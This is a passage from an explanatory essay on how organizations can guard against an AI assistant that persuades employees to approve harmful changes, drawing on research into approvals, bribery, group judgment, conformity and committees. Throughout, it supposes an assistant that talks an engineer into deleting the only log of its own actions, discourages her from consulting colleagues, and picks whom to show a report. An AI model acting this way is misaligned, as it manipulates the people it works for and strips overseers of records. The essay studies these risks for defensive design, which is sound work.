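| One named person | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 67% | 58% | Almost never |
| Both of two | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| Any four of five | 0.7% | 6% | 2% |
| All five | 0.03% | 6% | 23% |

Requiring four of five does better than requiring two of two in every column, though it takes up more people's time. Insisting on the fifth approval is worthwhile only if the approvers really are independent. If they share 30% of their risk, the fifth approval stops hardly any more bad changes and blocks many more good ones. (Lower thresholds lead to ordinary majority voting, which a persuader can attack in other ways.)

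### Approvers who rely on each other

All these figures depend on approvers being equally careful whether or not someone else is also checking. Sah and Stiglitz drop that assumption in the second half of their analysis, where each reviewer chooses how promising a project must look before accepting it. In their model, reviewers in a hierarchy set a lower standard than reviewers in a polyarchy. This is reasonable because someone else will also check the project, and two very strict reviewers in a row would reject too many good ones.

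This means a persuader may find each of two approvers easier to win over than a sole approver. The second approval would still be worth having unless the effect were very large. If having a colleague raised each approver's chance of giving in from 20% to 30%, both would approve a bad change 9% of the time, compared with 20% for a sole approver. The benefit would disappear only if each approver's chance rose to about 45%.

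Outright rubber-stamping, or approving something without examining it because someone else supposedly has, is a more serious problem. It is one of three dangers that the political scientist Scott Sagan identified in nuclear security. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities, but Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could produce less security. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarizes his reasons. First, extra safeguards may share a weakness with existing ones. For example, a DC-10 airliner's three hydraulic lines all ran through the part of the fuselage that was destroyed in an accident. Second, people check less thoroughly when they know others are checking. Third, people who feel safer take more risks, so an engineer might submit a change she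 has doubts about because the security team will catch any problem.

Norman, a design specialist, illustrates the second danger with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had helped review it, and he suspects that they missed the fault partly because there were so many of them. That is plausible, but one crash isn't enough evidence, since five reviewers might have missed the fault too.

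Matthew Bunn, who also studies nuclear security, pointed out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that Sagan's warning depends heavily on numbers nobody had measured. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one alert guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards do best, at 84%, four do about as well as one, and six are useless. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level instead of by 15 points. Six guards are then about 91% effective. If the loss is only 5% per guard, the force's effectiveness soon approaches 100% as guards are added.

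Bunn found no public data on which version is closest to the truth. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) reported a computer simulation that supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Because the simulation was built from those hypotheses, it shows that they can produce the effect, but not how strong the effect is in practice. Bunn also gave reasons why larger groups might do better. Guards who expect to win are less likely to run away, and a larger force has enough people to apply a two-person rule. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

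The little evidence on approvals suggests that companies should worry less about the number of approvers than about whether each one feels responsible. A security reviewer who knows that hers is the only check on logging has much more reason to read the change than five engineers who all receive the same automatic request.

Real criminals have also defeated two-person rules by putting the same pressure on both people. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a 2004 robbery at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Two managers had to work together to open the vault, so the thieves took the families of two managers hostage and got away with £26 million. The guide also discusses the 1984 assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. She had ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, and extra security staff were posted at her residence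 after death threats. Two of her Sikh guards, one a long-serving favorite and the other new, then conspired to kill her. Separate background checks on the two men would have revealed little about what they might do together.

### Two officials and one bribe

Experiments on bribery come closer to showing how often a second person with the power to refuse does so, which robberies and simulations don't show. Economists ran them to test the four-eyes principle, which anti-corruption bodies had long recommended.

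*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) describes a bribery experiment with 192 participants in Munich. A "briber" could send money to an "official", who could turn it down, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and return a favor. The favor cost the official a little and earned the briber a good deal. It cost outsiders more than the two of them gained, by reducing either other participants' pay or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. Each group played ten rounds.

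In some sessions, two officials had to decide together. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If that didn't produce agreement, the honest choice prevailed, so either official could block the deal.

Schikora notes that if two officials decided independently, a briber who succeeds against one with probability *p* should succeed against both with probability *p*². A single official went through with the corrupt deal 25% of the time, so pairs should have done so about 6% of the time. That estimate is rough because larger bribes worked better. Pairs actually went through with it 47% of the time when each official received the full bribe, and 42% of the time when they had to split it, even though bribers then offered more. Schikora analyzed the messages and found that arguments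 about profit crowded out arguments about the harm to others.

The rule failed even though it gave each official a veto. The officials first chose separately, but each then learned what the other wanted, and they could discuss it. They also stayed together for ten rounds, so the pair could learn that cooperating with the briber was profitable. If only the first choices had counted, an official who wanted the deal would have had no chance to persuade a reluctant partner.

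Results from other laboratories are mixed. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the other side of the deal, so that two people had to agree before offering a bribe. This made no difference when participants played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts three such experiments, two of which found more corruption under the four-eyes principle and one less. Second approvals clearly don't have the large and reliable effect that multiplying the probabilities would predict, though these results don't show that they generally backfire.

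Requiring a second person's approval may not prevent dishonesty when both people profit from it. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had one player roll a die in private and report the number. A second player saw the report, then did the same. If the two numbers matched, each player received that number of euros, and otherwise neither received anything. Honest reports would match about 17% of the time. Pairs reported a match in 81.5% of rounds, compared with 55% for people who played both parts alone.

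The second player here is in a position similar to that of a second approver who has already seen the first approval and gains by agreeing. Five of the 20 first players reported a six in all 20 rounds, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. Among the other 15 pairs, only five second players reported a match every time. The numbers are small, and both players saw each other's reports after every round, so either could have influenced the other. A repeat in Britain found a weaker version of the same pattern.

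Weisel and Shalvi then changed who gained from a match. When the second player received one euro whatever happened, the share of matches fell to about 42%. It fell by nearly as much when only the first player's pay was fixed, even though the second player still had the same reason to lie. So an organization may be able to make approvals more honest by removing just one person's stake in the outcome.

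Later studies have partly confirmed the main result. A replication by Wouda and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect, according to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*. Du, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*, report that working in pairs also increases dishonesty when the partners sit face to face. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found that an oath to be honest reduced dishonesty, but commitment to another person did not affect it. The shared payoff may therefore matter more than loyalty to the partner.

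### From bribery to persuasion

The participants in these experiments knew they were breaking a rule or harming someone, and they earned money by doing so. An approver whom an AI system has persuaded is in a different position. The engineer believed that removing the log was right and earned no money from it.

A security reviewer who gains nothing from the change has less reason to go along with the engineer than Schikora's second official had to go along with the first. Adding that reviewer is therefore unlikely to nearly double the assistant's chance of success, as adding a second official did in Munich. The exception would be a company that pays both the engineer and the reviewer a bonus for releasing software on time, because both can then gain from a bad change.

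A more worrying consequence is that the engineer can put the assistant's case to the security reviewer openly and without risk. She sincerely believes it, and she has a reputation for knowing the system better than anyone. Bribery usually has to stay secret, and an official who approaches an honest colleague risks being reported. Extra approvers therefore make a bribe harder to hide, but they do little to stop an honest mistake from spreading.

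Two people with separate vetoes may not decide independently, especially if they see each other's choices and talk before those choices are final. This probably does carry over, but how much it matters for AI persuasion is an open question. To find out, researchers could run a fairly easy experiment in which an AI system argues for a harmful change to pairs of reviewers. They could show the first reviewer's approval to half of the second reviewers and compare how often the two groups of second reviewers give in. This would give a rough value for *b*, at least for that kind of decision.

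### Making a second approval count

Even without that experiment, an organization can make its approvers more independent. The most useful step is probably to give them separate information. The security reviewer should look at the change itself and at records that the assistant didn't write, and should reach a verdict before seeing the engineer's. In the payment example, the second employee should telephone the supplier at a number already on file rather than reread the email. If measures like these cut the common share of the risk from 0.3 to 0.1, two approvers would let a bad change through about 5% of the time. That is better than five approvers achieve at the old level, and it blocks far fewer good changes. However, a reviewer working separately may make a mistake that the engineer's knowledge would have prevented. Letting the two talk after both verdicts are recorded keeps most of the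 benefit, so long as nobody can turn a refusal into an approval without someone else looking at it.

Approvers should also have different reporting lines. If the engineer and the reviewer answer to the same manager, a persuader who wins over that manager can put pressure on both. Weisel and Shalvi's experiment with fixed payments suggests that at least the reviewer's pay should not depend on how many changes go through. None of this helps if a more senior person, acting alone, can overrule the reviewer.

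Random assignment of the second approver stops the assistant, or an engineer it has persuaded, from choosing someone easy to persuade. Suppose ten people can act as second approver. Nine of them have a 15% chance of giving in, and one has a 65% chance, so the average is still 20%. If the engineer can always send her changes to the one who gives in most often, a bad change gets through 13% of the time, compared with 4% under a random draw. The draw has to happen after the request is submitted, and withdrawing the request must not lead to a new draw. Random assignment also helps less if the assistant already works with all ten every day and has had months to win their trust.

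Finally, an organization can limit repeated requests. The assistant's chance of getting past two independent approvers is about 8% with two attempts and 56% with 20. But it is hard to decide what counts as the same request, because an assistant could reword a refused change or remove the log in three small steps that each look harmless. The limit therefore has to apply to what the changes do, not to how the assistant describes them.

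A hard limit also blocks people who have fixed whatever was wrong the first time. It may be better to let them try again but send the new request to the same reviewers, with the earlier refusal and its reasons attached. The organization can also treat refusals as warnings. If one refusal in ten led someone to investigate the assistant and stop its requests, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would fall from 56% to 28%, without adding an approver or blocking any more changes.

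## Asking colleagues and discussing in a group

A company that requires a second approval for only a short list of actions has to rely on people asking each other about everything else. The engineer could have asked a colleague whether to remove the log. That takes ten minutes and delays nothing if the colleague sees no problem. But the engineer can ignore the answer, so asking protects the company only if the conversation improves her beliefs.

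She could also have spent those ten minutes thinking alone. If that works just as well, she has little reason to bother a colleague. A fair test of discussion therefore has to account for the extra time it gives people to think.

### Groups of three and strangers' lies

Most people, including trained professionals, are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. *Group discussion improves lie detection* (Klein and Epley, 2015) reports four experiments testing whether groups of three do better. In the first two, participants watched videos of people making statements and judged whether each was true, either alone or after a group discussion. In the third, participants watched *Golden Balls*, a British game show whose contestants had good reason to lie to each other because up to £100,000 was at stake.

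Medical Xpress' *New study finds group discussion improves lie detection* (2015) reports that groups were right 61.7% of the time in the first experiment and 60.3% in the second, compared with about 53.6% for individuals in both. On the game show, where guessing would give 50%, groups scored 53.2% and individuals 48.7%.

These gains are small. In the first experiment, discussion led to about one more correct verdict in every twelve. On the game show, where people lied deliberately with money at stake, the gain was about one in 22, and the groups still did little better than chance. Three colleagues' shared sense of whether someone is lying is therefore weak evidence.

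The source of the gain matters more for design than its size. Klein and Epley also created artificial groups by averaging the judgments of three people who had never spoken to each other. Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village* reports that these groups scored 54% in the first experiment, so almost all of the improvement came from talking. Nearly all of the improvement was in catching lies. Groups recognized 63.9% of lies and individuals 51.2%, while the two did about equally well on true statements. If groups had merely become more suspicious, they would have done worse on true statements.

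In the fourth experiment, some people discussed a statement before recording their own judgment, and others recorded theirs first. According to Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying*, those who discussed first made better individual judgments. Perhaps people who have committed to an answer stick to it. This result conflicts with the advice to have approvers record their verdicts before they talk. For a required approval, separate verdicts still seem worthwhile, even though they probably lower accuracy by a few points. For informal advice, where nobody has a veto to protect, it may be better to talk first.

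Other researchers have had mixed results. Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues, in *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, list two studies in which groups did no better than individuals and one in which established groups did better. In their own experiment, 250 people read accounts of holidays, half of them invented, and judged each one twice. Between the two judgments, most participants read what other people had decided and why. Accuracy rose by only about two percentage points, and reading thirteen opinions helped no more than reading one. A control group read a short summary of the story instead. How much they improved didn't clearly differ from how much people who read one other opinion did, so part of the benefit may have come from judging the story a second time.

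### Discussing or counting votes

An experiment at Stanford University had a different result for averaging. Students judged whether social media posts about health, science and civics were true, working either alone or in one of 40 groups of three that discussed each post and agreed on an answer. The groups identified 89.5% of the false posts and individuals 82.1%. But when the researchers took a majority vote of three randomly chosen individuals who had worked alone, the combined answers identified 90.1%.

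*Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked 49 freelancers to identify which paragraph of a three-paragraph news article a language model had written. The freelancers first worked alone, then discussed the same articles in groups of two or three. Their accuracy rose by about nine points, but they saw every article twice, so Hamlin and colleagues' worry about second looks applies here too. The models were GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, which are very old. Half of the groups also had a chatbot that prompted them to explain their reasoning, but it made no significant difference to accuracy.

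The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each experiment. The figures for machine-written text come from the groups without the chatbot.

| Task | Alone | With discussion | Separate judgments combined | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers' statements on video | 53.6% | 61.7% | 54% | 50% |
| The same, repeated with new statements | 53.6% | 60.3% | not given | 50% |
| Game-show contestants | 48.7% | 53.2% | not given | 50% |
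| Social media posts, true and false | 76.0% | 80.3% | 83.8% | 50% |
| Machine-written paragraphs | 45.8% | 54.8% | not given | 33% |

Differences in how accurate people were alone explain most of the disagreement about averaging. If three people each recognize a false post 82% of the time and vote independently, their majority is right about 91% of the time. If each is right 53.6% of the time, as in Klein and Epley's lie experiments, the majority is right only 55% of the time, because voting builds on individual accuracy and these participants did little better than chance. Discussion can still help in such cases if one person noticed the speaker's hesitation and another noticed that the story made no sense.

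Majority voting lowers accuracy when most people are wrong to begin with. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), an AI system gave people systematically wrong guidance during a demanding drone task. Simulated majority votes by groups of eight participants were right only 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

This suggests using votes or separate reports for tricks that most employees can recognize, like ordinary phishing. Votes and separate reports are quick, and they keep one person's mistake from spreading to others. If a manipulation would fool most people, a vote confirms the mistake, and a company gains more from a discussion among people with different knowledge. But the company rarely knows in advance which kind of manipulation it faces. It could collect separate judgments first and hold a discussion only when they differ, but this fails when everyone has fallen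 for the same argument. So for the few decisions that could do serious damage, the company should hold the discussion even if everyone agrees.

A group should also be free to reach no verdict. In another experiment, groups of six students judged whether people were lying and could declare themselves "hung", like a jury. Groups that did so more often were more accurate, probably because they avoided the hardest cases. If a group reaches no verdict about the log, it should leave the log in place.

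The groups in these experiments judged recordings and texts, so the liars could not reply to them, but an AI assistant can respond to every doubt the engineer brings back from a colleague. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI agent trained to mislead harmed teams of people who discussed how much influence to give it, but it was giving answers in a trivia game rather than talking someone into a harmful act. Most of the case for discussion as a defense against AI is therefore inferred from how groups handle human liars and false texts.

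### Why people judge other people's arguments more strictly

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer an explanation for why discussion might help where private thought doesn't. In their argumentative theory, human reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate other people's arguments. People are lazy and biased in finding reasons for their own views, because a weak reason does them little harm until somebody objects, but they are more demanding when someone else is trying to convince them. A person thinking alone therefore tends to pile up reasons for what she already believes.

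Mercier and several colleagues tested this in 2016. Participants solved logic puzzles and wrote down their reasons. Later they saw some of their own answers and reasons again, presented as another participant's. More than half of those who missed the switch rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong.

Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026), in *Thinking together*, compared group discussion with private reflection. They asked 111 students to rate the truth of four news stories, two of them false. The students then discussed two of the stories in groups of three for six minutes and wrote down their own reasoning about the other two. On a six-point accuracy scale, ratings of the false stories improved by 0.51 after discussion and by 0.20 after private writing, though the smaller improvement could be due to chance. Students who had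 discussed first also did better on the false story they later considered alone, possibly because they had learned something from the discussion.

This comparison bears directly on the engineer's case, but the evidence is weak. The difference between discussing and writing was barely statistically significant, and it rests on two false stories, one about vaccines and one about mammograms. Ratings of true stories didn't improve and may have got slightly worse, so part of the effect may be that students became more suspicious in general, as players of the fake-news games did. Carbone and colleagues also had every student speak in turn at the start, which often doesn't happen in ordinary meetings.

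Mercier and Sperber's theory implies that the engineer should already be examining the assistant's arguments strictly, because they are someone else's. Perhaps she did at noon, but by the evening she had accepted them as her own reasons and was judging them leniently. Her colleague has not yet accepted them, so the theory predicts that he will be a better critic than she is, even if he is no cleverer and no more suspicious by nature.

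A colleague's criticism achieves more when he can show that he is right. Groups do very well on logic puzzles because most people recognize the correct answer once someone explains it. A colleague who says that no other record of the assistant's actions exists can prove it in a few minutes by searching the servers. It is much harder to prove that the assistant left something out on purpose, or that a future investigation is worth a slower service today.

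### Comparing different versions of the story

Colleagues help most if they haven't heard the same one-sided account. Druckman and Nelson showed this for political framing in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003). Participants read an article that presented campaign finance reform either as a matter of free speech or as a way to limit the power of special interests. Discussing it with people who had read the same version didn't change the effect of the framing, but discussing it in a group that included readers of both versions eliminated the effect.

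If the assistant has told the whole team that the logging slows the service, the engineer gains little by asking a teammate. She should ask someone who thinks of the log differently, such as the security reviewer who uses it to investigate incidents. Druckman and Nelson supplied their participants with the opposing view, but in a company somebody has to hold that view already. Even if two opposing slants cancel out, the group may not end up with the truth.

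Conversations between colleagues in different roles could be a particular problem for a persuader that adapts its arguments to each listener. Suppose an assistant that wants a log removed tells the engineer that the log slows the service, and tells the security reviewer that a newer log has replaced it. When the two compare notes, they have a discrepancy to investigate. The assistant can avoid this by telling everyone the same thing, but then one person who sees a flaw in the argument can point it out to everyone. An assistant that expects people to talk therefore has to give up some of the advantage of personalized persuasion. But if it gives each person a different true argument, comparing notes may only make its case look stronger.

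### When five people count as one

Discussion can also remove the benefit of voting. In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) had 250 students at the University of Pittsburgh judge political claims and other facts in groups of five. The groups decided by majority vote, and each member earned a dollar for a correct decision. In some sessions, members could exchange messages for up to three minutes before voting.

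Over all the statements, chatting raised the groups' accuracy from 53% to 60%. But the effect depended on how likely people were to be right on their own:

| Statements | Individual votes, no chat | Individual votes, after chat | Group decision, no chat | Group decision, after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (most people right at first) | 77% | 81% | 92% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 57% | 52% | 56% |
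| Hard (most people wrong at first) | 33% | 44% | 22% | 44% |

On the easy statements, chatting made individual votes more accurate but group decisions less accurate, because members now tended to be wrong about the same statements. Five independent voters who are each right 77% of the time should produce a correct majority 92% of the time, which is exactly what the silent groups achieved. After chatting, individuals were right 81% of the time. Independent voters with that accuracy would reach a correct majority 95% of the time, but the groups that had chatted managed only 83%. In all three rows, a group of five that had talked was about as accurate as a single one of its members.

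Burdea and Woon describe the split by difficulty as exploratory, because they couldn't know in advance which statements the students would find hard. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if people in a chat settle on a shared answer. It means discussion can stop a group from voting for something false, but can also mislead one that was about to get it right.

Both situations could arise with the log. If the assistant's argument has convinced most of the team, discussion gives the few doubters a chance to persuade the others, though the groups facing hard statements still got more than half of them wrong. If it has convinced only the engineer, a quick vote would probably save the log, while a meeting would let her try to persuade colleagues who would have voted against her. A company can guard against this by collecting votes before and after the meeting and treating a large shift toward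 a risky action as a reason to wait.

Group polarization is another danger. Members who lean the same way before a discussion often lean further that way afterward. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) recruited residents of Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one. Participants discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups with others from their own city. Most of the liberal groups became more liberal and most of the conservative groups more conservative, even in what members said privately afterward. The members of each group also came to agree more closely with one another.

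Psychologists usually give two reasons for group polarization. A group that leans one way produces more arguments for that side, so members hear new reasons for what they already thought. People also like to be seen as holding the group's values at least as strongly as others do. Both tendencies would help an assistant push a team that is already proud of its speed to move even faster. The assistant could do this without joining the meeting, by giving a few members good arguments beforehand.

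Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows, as Garold Stasser and William Titus found in the 1980s. If all five engineers have heard about the slow service, but only one knows that the log is the sole record, they may spend most of the meeting on the slow service. A chair can counter this by asking each person in turn what they know that the others might not.

### One person who refuses

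Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s showed how hard it is to disagree with a unanimous group. Participants had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth, a task that people working alone almost never got wrong. The other people in the room were secretly working with Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. In those rounds, participants gave the wrong answer about 37% of the time, although roughly a quarter of them never gave in.

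Participants went along with the majority only about a quarter as often when one ally in the room gave the right answer. Someone who gave a different wrong answer from the majority also helped, so part of the benefit came from seeing that disagreement was possible. But when the ally started giving the majority's answers halfway through, participants began making many more mistakes again. The increase was smaller if the ally left the room instead.

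Stanley Milgram found a similar effect under pressure from an authority. In his experiments, a researcher told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Of 40 participants acting alone, 26 continued to the highest voltage. In one variation, two actors posed as fellow participants and refused to continue partway through, and only 4 of 40 participants went to the end. When the actors obeyed instead, 29 of 40 went to the end, close to the rate for participants acting alone. Historians have since questioned how many participants believed the shocks were real. This makes the exact rates doubtful, but it does not obviously explain why so many fewer participants continued when the actors refused.

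Another of Milgram's variations, however, suggests a risk in dividing authority. When someone else pressed the switch and the participant had only a minor task in the procedure, 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end. A reviewer who sees his signature as a small part of someone else's decision may go along just as easily.

These results suggest that a group needs only one member willing to object aloud. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) found something similar when people took advice from several AI systems at once. People relied too much on a panel that strongly agreed. A single dissenting system reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

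Most of Asch's and Milgram's participants already had doubts before an ally spoke up. They could see the lines or hear the protests, and the ally made it easier to act on those doubts. An engineer who is sincerely persuaded has no such doubt. A colleague who speaks up for the log can free others who were keeping quiet, but he will have to convince her with reasons. If a company appoints someone to argue against every proposal, the others may also discount his arguments because they know it is his job. Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found in 2001 that people playing devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking than people who really disagreed.

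### Does a persuaded person persuade others?

Asking a colleague about an AI assistant's argument exposes the colleague to it too. Whether the colleague resists it depends partly on how well persuasion works secondhand. James Druckman, Matthew Levendusky and Audrey McLain (2018) studied this by having some participants watch partisan television news and then discuss the topic with others who had not watched. The programs also changed the opinions of people who only joined the discussion, and the size of the change depended on whether the group's members all supported one party or were mixed.

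An AI system's arguments might lose some of their force when a person repeats them. The debaters' contest suggested that the AI won largely by producing many checkable claims very quickly. The engineer will remember perhaps four or five of the assistant's claims and won't have an instant answer to each objection, so she should be less persuasive than the assistant was.

On the other hand, her colleague trusts her more than he trusts the assistant, and she may leave out where the argument came from because by now it seems like her own. It is unknown which effect is larger, and the answer probably varies with how much the colleague knows. An easy precaution is to require anyone who asks for advice on a listed change to say whether an AI system proposed it and to attach the conversation.

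The problem grows when the assistant also takes part in the conversation. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that AI agents shifted the conventions of human groups just by participating, without persuasive messages or a special role.

### Getting people to ask at all

Everything so far assumes that people do consult their colleagues. But people usually ask for advice when they are unsure, and successful persuasion removes their doubts. By the end of the afternoon, the engineer feels less need to consult anyone than she did at the start. A policy that tells employees to ask a colleague whenever they have doubts therefore fails when manipulation has worked best.

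A persuader can also give people reasons to keep quiet, as human fraudsters often do. In one common scam, the caller pretends to be a grandchild in trouble and begs the victim not to tell the parents. Other fraudsters warn that the bank's own staff are under investigation. An AI assistant can be subtler. The assistant's remark that the engineer hardly needed a meeting was true and flattering, and it also gave her a reason not to ask her colleagues. It could just as well have said that they were busy, or that the security team always takes a week.

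It makes more sense to tie the rule for consulting others to the action than to the assistant's advice. For anything on the short list, the deployment software can prompt the engineer for the name of the person consulted and what that person said, whether or not the engineer feels any doubt. Another possible response is to teach people to treat any advice against consulting others as a reason to consult them, which doesn't require them to judge the argument itself. But an honest assistant will often say, correctly, that a small change doesn't need a meeting, and engineers who called a colleague each time would soon stop.

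The engineer can still choose a friend who always agrees, or phrase the question to get the answer she wants. "Is it all right if I drop that slow logging?" invites a yes. "Who would miss this log if it were gone?" makes the colleague think and doesn't reveal what she hopes to hear. The software could ask someone who uses the log this second question, in the same words every time, so that neither the engineer nor the assistant chooses the wording.

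## How a persuader can win over a committee

The engineer can ignore her colleagues' advice, so a company may prefer to give the decision to a committee on which she has one vote.

The classic argument for committees is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose eleven people vote on whether a proposal is good. Each has a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right 92% of the time, and a larger committee would do even better. But this works only if members are right more than half the time. If a persuader lowers each member's chance of being right to 40%, the majority is right only 25% of the time, less often than any single member. Adding more such members makes the majority even less reliable, and with 101 of them it would be right about 2% of the time.

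The persuader doesn't have to reach everyone. If it wins three of the eleven outright and leaves the other eight alone, the majority is right only 55% of the time. Very large electorates aren't necessarily safe either. Heese and Lauermann's *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (2019) studies voters who would choose correctly if left alone, much as Condorcet's theorem predicts. A persuader who gives them additional information can bring about any outcome. The result holds for some equilibrium, meaning a pattern of voting in which nobody gains by voting differently, so the persuader won't always succeed.

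Members of a small committee know one another and draw conclusions from how the others vote, so a persuader can win several votes by convincing one person.

### A sponsor who never lies

*Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) is a mathematical study of how someone with a proposal, the sponsor, can get a committee to approve it. The sponsor wants approval whatever the consequences. Any member who studies the sponsor's report would learn whether the proposal is good for her. The sponsor can't falsify the report but can choose whom to show it to.

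A member gains *G* if the committee approves a proposal that is good for her, and loses *L* if it approves one that is bad for her. Rejection leaves her where she was. Studying the report costs her *c* in time and effort. Before reading anything, she thinks the proposal has a chance *p* of being good for her. She has three options:

- Reject the proposal, which gives her 0.
- Approve it without reading the report, which gives her *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average.
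- Read the report and approve only if the proposal is good for her, which gives her *pG* − *c* on average.

Comparing these options in pairs gives three thresholds:

$$p_- = \frac{c}{G}, \qquad p_0 = \frac{L}{G+L}, \qquad p_+ = 1-\frac{c}{L}$$

Below *p*₋, reading isn't worth the trouble, because the proposal is so unlikely to be good for her. Above *p*₀, she would rather approve unread than reject. Above *p*₊, she is so confident that she won't spend time checking for a loss she doesn't expect. With *G* = *L* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Caillaud and Tirole adapt their names for the resulting types from a guide to lobbying:

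| Chance that the proposal is good for her | Type | If she can't see the report | If she can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Hard-core opponent | Rejects | Rejects without reading |
| 10% to 50% | Mellow opponent | Rejects | Reads, then decides |
| 50% to 90% | Moderate ally | Approves | Reads, then decides |
| 90% or more | Champion | Approves | Approves without reading |

If a moderate ally decides alone, the sponsor keeps the report from her, even though she would like to read it. She will approve without it, and reading it might change her mind.

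### One reader and two approvals

Suppose the engineer and the security reviewer must both approve a change to the logging. The engineer cares only about the speed of the service, and there is a 60% chance that the change will improve it enough to be worthwhile. The reviewer wants that speed too, but also needs a record of what the assistant does. There is a 40% chance that the change will provide both. Any change that is good for the reviewer is therefore good for the engineer, but not the other way around. Caillaud and Tirole call interests like these nested.

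The reviewer would refuse the change based on what he knows at the start. The sponsor, here the AI assistant, shows the report only to the engineer. She reads it, and 60% of the time she finds that the change is good for her and supports it. The reviewer knows that she has read the report. Given her support, the chance that the change is also good for him is 0.4/0.6, or 67%. This exceeds his 50% threshold, so he approves without reading the report, and the change goes through 60% of the time.

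This is a persuasion cascade, in which one member's approval wins over others who trust that member. The assistant told no lies and both members reasoned correctly, yet one in three approved changes speeds up the service but leaves the reviewer without his record. Reading the report himself would have been worth 0.3 to him on average, instead of 0.2. The assistant doesn't offer him the report because he would then approve only 40% of the time.

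If the two members' interests are unrelated, the reviewer learns nothing from the engineer's approval, so the assistant has to show him the report. He then approves 40% of the time. The engineer, a moderate ally, approves without reading it, so the chance that both approve is also 40%. It would be 24%, the product of the two members' chances, only if both read the report.

The cascade doesn't require the reviewer to share the engineer's interests completely. Caillaud and Tirole also consider cases where their interests are nested with some probability and unrelated otherwise. With the numbers used here, a 37.5% chance that they are nested is enough for the reviewer to follow the engineer.

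An engineer who is too enthusiastic is no use to the assistant. If she is 95% likely to benefit, she won't read the report, so the reviewer learns nothing from her support. Even if she had to read it, her approval would raise his confidence only to 42%, because she would approve of nearly anything. The assistant has to show the reviewer the report instead, and its chance of success falls to 40%. The table shows the assistant's best result in each case, with the reviewer's chance of benefiting fixed at 40%.

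| How their interests are related | Engineer's chance of benefiting | Who reads the report | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 60% | Engineer | 60% |
| Nested | 80% | Engineer | 80% |
| Nested | 95% | Reviewer | 40% |
| Unrelated | 60% | Reviewer | 40% |
| Opposed (whatever helps one harms the other) | 60% | Nobody | 0% |

The best person for the assistant to convince is therefore the most sympathetic one whose approval still matters to the doubters. In Conner's *Aim for the Middle* (2008), a short article on the research, Tirole gives the example of the *Financial Times* endorsing Tony Blair before he became Britain's prime minister. The newspaper's support was valuable because it was neither his ally nor a determined enemy.

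### How an extra veto can help the persuader

If the reviewer decided alone, the assistant would have to show him the report, and he would approve 40% of the time. Giving the engineer a veto as well raises the chance of approval to 60%, because the reviewer can now rely on her instead of reading the report. That is still lower than if the engineer decided alone, since she would always approve without reading the report.

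Caillaud and Tirole prove a more general version for members chosen at random. Suppose half the staff are mellow opponents with a 16% chance of benefiting, and half are hard-core opponents with a 9% chance. A single decider approves 8% of the time, because hard-core opponents refuse to read the report and mellow opponents who read it find a benefit 16% of the time. A committee of two has a 75% chance of including at least one mellow opponent. If members' interests are nested and she supports the proposal after reading the report, a hard-core colleague's estimated chance of benefiting rises to 56%, and he follows her. The committee therefore approves 12% of the time. Adding a member helps the sponsor because the committee is more likely to include someone who will read the report, and her support can persuade a colleague who wouldn't have read it.

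This depends on the members being like-minded. If their interests were unrelated, the same committee would never approve anything. When each member's chance of benefiting stays the same, closer agreement among members never hurts the sponsor and often helps it. A company that fills a committee with like-minded people, perhaps so that meetings go smoothly, makes the committee easier to win over.

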